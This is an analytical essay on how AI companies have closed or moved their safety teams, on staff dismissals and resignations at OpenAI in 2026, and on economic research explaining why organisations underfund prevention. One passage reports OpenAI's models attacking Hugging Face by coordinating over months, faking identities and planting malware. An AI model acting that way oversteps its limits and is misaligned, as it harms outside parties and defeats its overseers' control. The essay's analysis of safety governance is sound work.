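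People also disagree about how many teams OpenAI has closed. The Next Web called Preparedness the third safety structure the company had dismantled, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Mission Alignment would be the fourth. If OpenAI's denial about Preparedness is accepted, the total is three, including Mission Alignment, which mainly explained the company's mission.

### Google's moves into and out of DeepMind

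Google has kept its teams but moved them within the company. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research, the company's general computer-science division, would join Google DeepMind. He wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". In the same note, he moved the remaining teams in Research that built large models to DeepMind.

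Pichai also wrote that Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, a central group where it was investing more in testing. He expected the changes to clarify who was accountable for what. The note as a whole was about speed and simpler decisions, and covered phones and computer chips as well as AI.

Some of the people who went to Trust and Safety may have come from Responsible Innovation, an older ethics group that reviewed Google's internal projects against the company's published AI principles. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* cites four people familiar with the changes and reports that, early in 2024, the group had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it. A spokesperson promised that the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. Responsible Innovation had been part of global affairs, the division that received a much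 larger team two years later.

The second big move became public in late August 2026, when Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal email announcing that Google would transfer DeepMind's AI responsibility team to global affairs, which also handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the transfer to early September and puts the team at roughly 90 people. That is more than three times as many as Superalignment had when it closed.

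Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) reports that the team tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. Both kinds of work depend on access, because testers who know what the developers have just changed can look for the dangers that the change might bring. If they hear about it later, they may run outdated tests on the new model.

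Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises the Journal's finding that team members feared for the independence of their research and expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing. Without that information, they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

The refusals kept the team together, which suggests the company did not want it to gradually disappear. But they also meant that anyone who thought the move was harmful had to accept it or resign.

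Google denied that its safety programmes would suffer. It said that many of its teams worked on safety and responsibility, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their influence on its models and products. In 2024 Pichai had wanted such staff to be closer to the people who build the models. Both aims are sensible, but a team can sit in only one part of the organisation, and in 2026 Google gave up some of that closeness to developers.

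Google reversed its reasoning about where such a team should sit, but no published account establishes that it moved the same people into DeepMind and then out again. The 2024 group came from Google Research, while the 2026 team may also have included people whom DeepMind had employed all along or hired since. Tests for biological and nuclear risks have largely developed alongside the latest models, so at least some of the jobs are probably newer than the first move. Some overlap is likely, but how much is unknown.

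Three weeks before the move, on 5 August, Pichai and Demis Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and hand over the daily running of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Pichai said Kavukcuoglu would oversee the development of Gemini, research on the most advanced AI, and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers, but neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the responsibility team.

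Kavukcuoglu had other difficulties besides the late Gemini model. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that one of the Gemini project's leaders had gone to a competitor. Several employees had publicly resigned over an agreement that let the US military use Google's technology. A lab in that position might want fewer people who could slow a release. But a new head might also want to hand off work other than model-building, and the Journal describes the transfer as part of a broader integration of DeepMind with the rest of Google. The evidence so far fits either explanation.

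### Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

The best-known earlier cases involved teams that studied harm from existing products. Twitter's machine-learning ethics group, led by Rumman Chowdhury, examined the company's own algorithms and published its findings, including evidence that the photo-cropping tool favoured white faces. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and within days laid off about half the staff, including all but one member of the ethics group. He was cutting costs across the company, so the layoffs are weak evidence of what he thought of the group's work.

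Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers turn the company's AI principles into features. It had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft moved most of them to other teams in October 2022, leaving about seven, and laid off the rest in March 2023 during a round of 10,000 job cuts. Platformer, which broke the story, had a recording of an October meeting in which John Montgomery, the vice-president in charge of AI, told the team that senior executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. The recording is unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure. Microsoft kept the central office that sets its rules for responsible AI, and replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI overall, both in that office and in product teams.

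Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as The Information first reported. Most members joined the group that built generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. The company said they would continue to support responsible development across Meta.

### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic has had no well-known closure of a safety team comparable to these. It has lost individual researchers, including Mrinank Sharma, who has warned that AI is developing faster than people can control it. It has also gained researchers from the trouble at OpenAI. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, and so did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who wanted to concentrate on safety, as Meyer noted.

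This record is mildly encouraging, though it has several ordinary explanations. Anthropic is younger than OpenAI and DeepMind and has had less time to reorganise. It has also grown very quickly, and a company that is hiring in every department seldom needs to close one. Finally, it recruits people partly on its reputation for safety, so closing a safety team would harm it more than it would harm Microsoft. This could protect its teams as long as recruits care about that reputation, but it gives less protection against a gradual transfer of people or chips, which outsiders would not notice.

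Even less is known about xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 and which has said little about how it organises its safety staff. A lab that never announced a large safety team would be unlikely to make news by disbanding one, so the lack of a well-known closure at xAI should not count in its favour.

### Layoffs, transfers and departing leaders

Among these companies, only Twitter and Microsoft laid off the teams or what remained of them. Google, OpenAI and Meta transferred people instead. The difference probably has more to do with the labour market than with attitudes to safety. Twitter was shrinking, whereas the labs were short of people who understood large models and could quickly give a safety researcher another job. Transfers are also easier to reverse, at least at first, because the people and their knowledge are still at the company. However, a company has to admit to laying off a team,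 while after a transfer it can truthfully say that everyone is still employed without saying what they are working on.

Twitter's and Microsoft's teams studied products that people were already using, and could show visible results, such as a fairer photo-cropping tool. Preparedness and the Google team tested models for dangers that had mostly not happened yet. AGI Readiness, like Superalignment, was preparing for systems that did not exist. The Twitter and Microsoft teams suffered the only outright layoffs, which suggests that invisible returns are not the only thing that puts a team at risk. A bad enough year for the whole company, or a new owner, can evidently end a team whose results are visible.

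OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness as their heads resigned, and Google restructured Responsible Innovation around the time it lost its leader. A team without a leader has nobody to argue for it and is easier to merge. But a leader may also resign because they see a closure coming, so the timing doesn't reliably show who acted first. The heads of Mission Alignment and Preparedness took new jobs inside OpenAI, so a team can be broken up without its leader resigning.

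The companies gave similar explanations. Pichai wanted responsibility staff closer to the models, Google later wanted them closer to each other, and Brockman wanted safety more deeply integrated with development. Almost any reorganisation brings some people closer together, so companies can nearly always give this reason, and it is nearly always partly true. It would be more informative if they said whom the team had moved further away from and what they had done to make up for it.

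Outsiders learned of most of these changes from journalists. Bloomberg reported the end of Superalignment, Platformer the end of Mission Alignment, Wired the July merger, and the Wall Street Journal the transfer at Google. The exceptions are Pichai's 2024 note and Brundage's post, which contain much of what is known for certain about where people went. In the other cases, the public has a leaked memo or email, a few anonymous sources and a short company statement. These usually establish that a team has moved, but seldom show how many people it had, what they were working on, or whether anyone is still doing that work.

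## Does a reorganisation mean that less safety work gets done?

Closing a safety team is weak evidence that a company has cut safety work, since the team's members may continue the same work elsewhere in the company, but many critics draw a stronger conclusion. Within a week of Superalignment's closure, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that OpenAI had abandoned its concern about catastrophic risk. He considered whether the team had become obsolete, either because OpenAI had already learned to make advanced AI safe or because it had concluded that it would never build anything dangerous. In that case, he argued, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike could have moved to equally prestigious work on making models more capable, but they left. Salib thought that people who feared AI would give up one of the best places to work on the problem only if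 the company had clearly stopped supporting them. He also argued that even if OpenAI's leaders had merely changed their minds about the danger, closing the team after ten months was reckless.

This is fairly convincing about Leike, who gave much the same reason himself. It is less convincing about the 25 or so researchers whom OpenAI transferred, because Salib does not discuss what they did next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024 and became a sharp critic of it, said that some of them could still work on similar projects in their new teams (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024).

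### The case for embedded work

Embedded safety staff work inside the teams that build models or products. Several AI safety experts told The Information in 2024 that separating Superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake all along, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them" dynamic. Developers who think of safety as another department's job have little reason to mention a training change that might affect it. A safety researcher on their own team would probably hear about the change at the next meeting, while it was still easy to undo. A tester who doesn't see the model until it is finished can do little except recommend a filter or a delay.

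A central team can also become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, as The Next Web pointed out when it set out the case for OpenAI's changes to Preparedness. Many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason. Someone who finds a flaw and can change the code doesn't have to persuade another department to fix it.

Safety research and product work can also help each other. Leike co-invented the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which made chatbots useful as well as easier to control. Goldman notes that some of the best ways to stop today's models from writing malware came from researchers who were mainly worried about future AI.

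These arguments are strongest for work on models that already exist, such as testing them for dangerous knowledge. Researchers studying how to control systems that nobody has built yet have no product team to join, and a manager with a launch in six weeks would struggle to say what they were contributing.

### The case for a separate team

A separate team can see risks that cross departments. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models coordinated over months, faked identities and planted malware. A hacking specialist might have noticed the malware, and an alignment researcher might have noticed the unauthorised coordination, without either realising that they were looking at the same event. The Next Web worried mainly that the Preparedness changes had left no single team with an overview of the risks. OpenAI responds that its risk leads all report to Saachi Jain, which would help if she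 has the time and staff to combine what they tell her.

Banks had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) quotes Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, on senior managers who did not know how much their firms stood to lose on subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers). These managers knew about the mortgages on their firms' own books but missed the exposure through off-balance-sheet companies, trading partners and complex securities.

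A separate budget makes it harder for product teams to borrow safety staff. If a launch is late, a product team's manager will probably ask everyone on the team to help, including the safety researcher, and the lost month of research won't appear in any accounts. If safety staff had their own head, that person would at least have to agree first. But formal separation is not enough, since Superalignment had two well-known heads and still could not get its chips.

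The people who judge a risk also need a boss who does not gain from ignoring it. Ellul and Yerramilli argue that pay encourages traders and executives to take risks that raise profits now and cause rare but enormous losses later, and that only risk managers with real independence can restrain them. A lab manager whose reputation depends on a launch has a similar incentive. The Information criticised OpenAI's 2024 reorganisation for seeming to put more power directly under Sam Altman. The board's new Safety and Security Committee consisted of Altman and three other directors, who together made up half the board.

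A lab can combine designs by having safety researchers sit with the developers while a separate head sets the researchers' pay and priorities. NASA and the US Navy give some of their engineers comparable independence. An organisation chart that shows only where people sit leaves out who sets their pay and priorities, which matters more.

### Evidence from banks

Ellul and Yerramilli provide some of the best outside evidence on how much a risk manager's standing matters. They studied 72 large US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used annual reports and other filings to score each company's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009.

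The score combines six measures. Four cover whether the company has a risk officer, whether that person is a senior executive, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two cover the financial experience of the directors on the board committee that oversees risk, and how often that committee meets. An alternative version in the paper's *Internet Appendix* also includes reporting to the board.

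The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Companies that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next, even when each company was compared only with itself. A permanent difference between companies, such as a cautious tradition, therefore can't explain that result.

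Outside the crisis years, however, companies with higher scores did not have better share returns, so a shareholder in 2005 would have had no obvious reason to value the risk officer's work.

A bank whose managers become more cautious may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time, so the lower risk could be wrongly attributed to the promotion. The study's further tests suggest that this is not the whole explanation, though it describes the effects of caution and promotion as very hard to separate. The study also found that the banks with the highest tail risk in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next eleven years, so the bad experience did not lead them to catch up with other banks.

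A later law, the Dodd-Frank Act, provided a stricter test. After 2010 it required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied and with banks just below the size limits. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and one comparison gave weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it. Meanwhile, the word "risk" appeared an average of 170 times in a bank's annual report in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

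The two studies are compatible because Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having the post matters, mostly at banks near the size limits, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing its holder had. Banks that appointed an officer only because the law required it may have given that person little power. Together the studies suggest that the title "head of safety" means little without rank and access to the board. OpenAI's safety teams report to a vice-president of research and safety, which does not clearly indicate high standing. Neither study measured whether risk analysts worked beside the traders or in a separate department, so they do not settle the argument about embedded work. AI labs also lack an equivalent of bad loans, which eventually show who was careless.

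### What makes the news

A team's closure makes a better news story than two safety testers joining a product team, because it has a date, a team name and often an angry former employee. For example, David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, advertised for a "safety transparency editor" on 10 September 2026. Few people outside the company would have noticed the advert, but his resignation about three weeks later made news around the world, and the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn (2026) mentioned the advert in its report on the resignation. Someone who counts only reported events will therefore tend to overestimate how much safety work is lost.

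Gradual losses of safety staff also go unnoticed. Kokotajlo described the departures of 2024 as people "individually giving up", and the public learned how many had left only because he gave an interview. A lab doesn't have to announce that it has stopped replacing safety staff, and the people who know most about the remaining work are still employed there and usually can't discuss it. The number of team closures is a poor measure because it can overstate or understate how much safety work has been lost. Better measures would be the number of safety staff, their share of compute, their power to stop a release and their freedom to object.

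### Headcount, compute and the power to stop

The best-known headcount figure comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that about 16 of the about 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. Those who had left included the co-founder John Schulman and several experienced researchers, such as Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Because they left the company, OpenAI lost their knowledge as well as their time.

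The count is a rough estimate by someone who had left four months earlier. It is unclear whether the 16 included new recruits, and the count left out people who worked on the safety of current products. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and its scientific approach to risk, but did not address the number. The count is also more than two years old, so it cannot show the effect of the 2026 reorganisations. Later figures cover single teams and are not comparable with it. A useful count would apply the same definition before and after a reorganisation and include people who spend only part of their week on safety.

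The main figure for compute is still the 1–2% that Superalignment reportedly received. Reorganisation makes safety's share harder to measure, because a lab can list a separate team's compute in its budget but may count an embedded researcher's experiments as part of training the next model.

OpenAI could still hold a model back after the reorganisation, whoever made these decisions. It slowed a model in early August 2026, after it had put safety under research and made the disputed changes to Preparedness. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that around the start of October it also shelved a launch of its Astra model, which had failed the company's own safety tests. In September, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the board's safety committee, which has the final say on safety decisions.

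Wallstreetcn's summary of Robinson's resignation essay describes a training run in which OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down. Somebody stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. A separate team might have stopped it sooner if it had been on call with clear permission to do so, but so might an embedded engineer with the same permission.

### The dismissals of October 2026

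Staff who can't safely object may have little effect even if they keep their jobs, chips and titles. OpenAI raised this worry when it dismissed three safety employees: the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and the programme manager Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information.

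Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports his account that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no written explanation. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working on commitments between labs to keep their models easy to monitor, and says that board members and senior executives knew about this work.

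OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain that Wang had been given this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about how hard Astra was to monitor.

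OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company adds that the three employees violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the employees' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators, and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

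OpenAI has not published details of the violations, so outsiders can't tell whether the punishment was fair. Wang agrees that she opened the email and disputes only that it justified firing her. Whether Korbak and Balesni were treated fairly largely depends on what they shared. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, made this point in a post that the Chinese news site ifeng reported. He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. It would also help to know what happens to product staff who break the same rules.

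Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from objecting. Employees who know only that three colleagues lost their jobs, and that at least two of them worked closely with outsiders, may decide to avoid outsiders. So far the evidence for this effect comes mainly from the three dismissed employees, who have an interest in the dispute.

Korbak and two colleagues write in their letter that until the week of their dismissal, more than two months after safety moved under research, OpenAI staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They also mention that 394 employees signed a petition on pacing AI development. Kokotajlo was more critical of the company in 2024, describing a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI risks. But if the three are right about the summer of 2026, the reorganisation had not stopped people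 from objecting.

### Robinson's resignation

In a separate event, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models.

Robinson objected mainly to the pace of work. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports his criticism of "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems appear. He thinks this is no longer acceptable because the failures grow with the models' abilities.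 He wants AI labs to adopt the layers of backup and slow planning used in nuclear power and aviation, and says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The August slowdown and the shelved Astra launch support its claim that it holds models back. Neither is evidence against Robinson's complaint that the ordinary pace between such pauses is too fast.

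Measuring headcount and compute would not reveal the problem he describes. If launches become more frequent, a safety team can keep all its people and compute and still have less time to examine each model. Twelve launches in three and a half years is an average of one every three and a half months.

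## Why do organisations underfund work whose success cannot be seen?

Work with visible results also takes priority over prevention in car factories, oil refineries, shipping companies and governments, whose cultures have little in common. OpenAI's culture, which David Robinson blamed for the company's hurry, may therefore not fully explain the problem there. Researchers in several fields have looked for the causes in how organisations measure, reward and schedule work. Five of their explanations could apply to AI labs, and none depends on managers being indifferent to safety.

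### Rewards for what an employer can measure

Economists were long puzzled that so many employees receive a fixed wage, since people work harder for a bonus. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains fixed wages with a model in which a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one.

Their main example is teaching. If schools pay teachers by their students' test scores, teachers have a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher went further and gave her geography students answers to a statewide test, to improve her performance rating.

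In the model, the worker gives attention t₁ to a task the employer can't measure and t₂ to one it can. The worker's cost, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on total attention, so moving attention between the tasks doesn't change it. The employer gains B(t₁, t₂) but sees only x = μ(t₂) + ε, a measure of the second task with random error ε. It pays a wage of αx + β, where α sets the strength of the bonus and β is fixed. People will do some work without a bonus because, up to a point, they like working. The unmeasured task is essential, meaning that the employer gains nothing if the worker ignores it completely (B(0, t₂) = 0).

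The best bonus in this model is zero. If the bonus α is even slightly positive, the worker can raise their pay only by giving more attention to the measured task, so they give it all their attention and the employer gains nothing. If α is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the employer asks. The result holds even for workers who don't mind an uncertain income, so it doesn't depend on the usual explanation for weak bonuses, that people dislike risk.

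Real jobs are less extreme. When measurable and unmeasurable tasks only partly compete for a worker's time, the best bonus for the measurable task is smaller but need not be zero. When doing the measurable task makes the other easier, a bonus for it helps both. Jan Leike's method of training models on people's ratings may be an example.

An employer can get more unmeasurable work by weakening rewards for measurable work. It can also assign the two kinds of work to different people and offer bonuses only to those whose output it can measure, which is an argument for a separate safety team. An embedded researcher whose manager judges everyone by the launch does both kinds of work in one job. Greg Brockman's instruction to weigh projects by "time-discounted revenue" probably works much like a rise in α, even if nobody's pay formula changed.

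The employer in the model wants both tasks done, so the model explains how a lab that values safety can still get too little of it. It doesn't apply to a lab that puts little value on safety.

Holmstrom and Milgrom extend the argument to machines, which workers on piece rates have little reason to look after if the company owns them. This may be why fast-food chains let franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales, but typically give the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus.

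### The capability trap

Neglecting a machine can also look like good management for a while. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from an engineer at a car company and draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and telecommunications.

In their model, output is the time people spend working multiplied by capability, which is how much an hour of work produces. Maintenance, training and improvement slowly raise capability, while wear and outdated methods lower it. Capability falls faster in organisations whose products and staff change quickly, as they do at AI labs.

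When output falls short of a target, managers press people to work more. Staff first give up breaks and evenings. Once they have no more hours to give, they take time from maintenance and training. Output rises at once, because capability takes months or years to decay. As it decays, each hour of work produces less and the shortfall returns. Managers then apply more pressure, which leaves even less time for upkeep. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap.

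Managers may not notice the trap, because they see the output but not everything their staff do to produce it. Suppose a target requires six more productive hours per person each week. Staff find two of those hours by wasting less time and four by skipping training and improvement work. Managers see six hours' worth of extra output, conclude that people had been slacking, and think their pressure increased effort three times as much as it did. When capability falls months later, they are likely to blame the staff again.

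When a plant starts doing more preventive maintenance, costs rise and output drops before breakdowns become rarer, because it must take working machines out of service while still repairing the ones that break. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months of an improvement programme that began in 1994. The managers persisted because they had already seen this pattern in a simulation game. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and the programme, which cost $320,000, created $43 million in value a year. One team had known for eight years how to stop the wasteful burning of butane. Under the programme, it did so in two weeks for $5,000, which saved $1.5 million a year.

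Lima is a single refinery, and BP's announcement that it would close the site may also have made staff there more focused. The chemical company Du Pont provides a better comparison. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted a similar programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. Plants with keener managers may have been more likely to adopt the programme, which would explain some of the gap.

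A lab's safety testers could fall into the same trap. If every launch is urgent, they may test each model by hand and never find time to automate the tests, so the next launch takes just as much work. This would fit Robinson's account of a company sprinting between launches, though it is only a guess about how the company tests its models.

In a refinery, the capability trap eventually becomes visible when pumps break. A lab that neglected research on controlling future systems might see no fall in output until those systems arrived. The trap therefore better describes what can happen to testing and monitoring than what happened to Superalignment.

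### Drift towards the edge of safety

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen wanted to explain why serious accidents continued at companies that had several layers of protection. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The company goes broke beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

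Managers press for changes that keep the organisation from failing economically, and staff look for ways to avoid overwork. Rasmussen argues that both pressures tend to move work towards the limit of what is safe. People vary how they do their jobs from day to day, and so discover methods that are cheaper or less tiring. A safety campaign can counter these pressures, but only while it lasts.

Several layers of protection make this drift harder to notice. If someone skips a check, the other layers usually hold and nothing happens, so skipping it seems safe. Whether it is safe depends on which checks other people have skipped, perhaps in another department. In 1987 a car ferry capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traces the disaster to decisions about the ship's design, its cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and the way the crew worked. Different people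 made these decisions at different times to save money or time, and none of them could easily see how the decisions combined. He argues that if one mistake had not set off such an accident, another probably would have later.

In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability*, the organisational psychologist Karl Weick (1987) called reliability a "dynamic non-event" and used examples from air traffic control. A controller may make hundreds of small corrections in a shift to keep aircraft apart, and the result is a day without incident. A manager who looks only at the result might conclude that fewer controllers are needed.

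A lab's layers of protection might include tests before release, a filter on the model's answers and a person who can stop a training run. If the lab shortens its tests once and the filter still works, the shorter tests can easily become normal. Robinson described how somebody at OpenAI had to stop a training run by hand. A manager could take this as evidence that the protections worked, or as a warning that one of them had already failed.

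Rasmussen relied heavily on accident reports, which can't show how common drift is because companies that cut costs without having an accident rarely appear in them. Field studies of companies under financial pressure are a better test.

### Who gets the credit

Companies also tend to promote people who rescue failing projects. One project leader credited such rescues for their own rise, Repenning and Sterman report. OpenAI's staff had an incident to investigate after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. If someone had prevented the attack, that person might have received no credit, because there would have been no incident to point to.

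Credit is hard to measure inside a company, but elections provide some numbers. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the country's roughly 3,100 counties. The spending covered both relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so permanent differences between counties can't explain the results.

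Increasing disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, and nationally, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, although each dollar prevented an estimated $7.37 of damage in one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

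Some details don't fit the conclusion that voters reward only what they can see. Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals. Spending on shared benefits such as clearing debris won none, though a clear street is easy to see. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than longer ones, so voters were not simply crediting the next president. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage and couldn't test whether voters had heard of the projects.

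Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, suspect that many voters had not. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study, in which opposition to preparedness came from a lack of information about its advantages rather than a lack of experience with disasters.

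The ballot measures suggest that voters' support for prevention is real, whereas people can favour it in a survey without giving anything up. Both sets of findings can be true if voters want prevention but don't know which politicians provided it. Executives may likewise sincerely value a safety team without knowing what it prevented last month, a problem that would be easier to fix than indifference.

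### Promises that stop being attractive

A lab can try to resist these pressures by promising resources in advance, as OpenAI did in 2023. Such a promise can fail even when the people who make it are sincere and nothing unexpected happens, as the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in their work on governments. The Nobel Prize committee's 2004 account of that work gives tax rates and monetary policy as examples.

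*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. Once the houses exist, however, protecting them is the best option left, so the government builds the dams. People foresee this and build the houses. The original plan was good, but it fails because the government remains free to change it later. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

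OpenAI's 20% promise looks similar. A promise of compute is most useful to a lab when the lab announces it, because it helps attract and keep researchers, and Leike said this one did. By the time the chips are due, the researchers have already joined, and the lab could use every chip for a product instead. The promise could fail this way even if OpenAI made it sincerely in 2023. But if Mira Murati was right that the commitment was never realistic, the simpler explanation is that OpenAI promised too much.

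In the flood-plain example, people don't believe the announcement, so it achieves nothing. The researchers at OpenAI, however, seem to have believed the promise. A lab that breaks such a promise will probably find it harder to recruit with the next one.

Kydland and Prescott's solution is a rule that removes the later choice, such as a law against building on the flood plain. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that such a rule can require different responses in different circumstances, as long as it sets them out beforehand. For example, a lab's promise of compute to its safety researchers could allow for a smaller amount during a shortage, if the lab also defined a shortage in advance.

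### A worked example

Suppose that a unit of compute earns a lab $3 million a year when the lab uses it for products. When the lab uses it for prevention, it cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss by 0.05 percentage points. The expected saving is 0.0005 × $10 billion, or $5 million, so prevention is the better use. Forty units would lower the chance from 4% a year to 2%. The lab would give up $120 million in earnings and save an expected $200 million. (All these figures are invented.)

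Now a new manager asks for proof that the forty units work. The obvious method is to compare accident rates with and without them. By the usual statistical standards, the manager would want only a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of years of records needed on each side is then about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,100.

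If ten labs bought the forty units and ten didn't, the twenty labs would need more than a century to produce these records, and by then the models and the dangers would have changed completely.

The manager's own experience is no better a guide. Moving all forty units from prevention to products would bring in an extra $600 million over five years, but would lower the chance of avoiding an accident in that time from 90% to 82%. Most managers who made this cut would therefore appear to have been right, and many would believe they were.

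The example so far assumes that the lab bears the whole loss. If it bears only a third, and the public or other companies bear the rest, a unit of prevention is worth about $1.7 million to the lab, though still $5 million in total. The lab can earn $3 million by using the same unit for products, so a lab that considered only its own accounts would underfund prevention even with perfect information. Prevention would pay the lab better than products only if it bore more than 60% of the loss.

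Delay can also lead to underfunding. If a lab bears the whole loss but the saving comes five years after the spending, whether it funds the work depends on how heavily it discounts the future.

| Situation | Value of a unit of prevention to the lab | Better than $3 million from products? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit is visible and immediate, and the lab bears the whole loss | $5 million | Yes |
| Same, but nobody can demonstrate the benefit | $5 million | Yes, but the manager may not believe it |
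| Benefit comes after five years, discounted at 10% a year | $3.1 million | Only just |
| Benefit comes after five years, discounted at 30% a year | $1.3 million | No |
| Lab bears a third of the loss | $1.7 million | No |

### Three causes and their remedies

Invisibility, delay and harm to others are separate causes of underfunding, so they need separate remedies. Invisibility is the main problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and it contributes to drift and to the lack of credit for prevention. Better evidence of what prevention achieves would help with all three. Delay matters more in the capability trap and in broken promises. In the flood plain example, everyone can already see what will happen, so a binding rule would help but better information would not.

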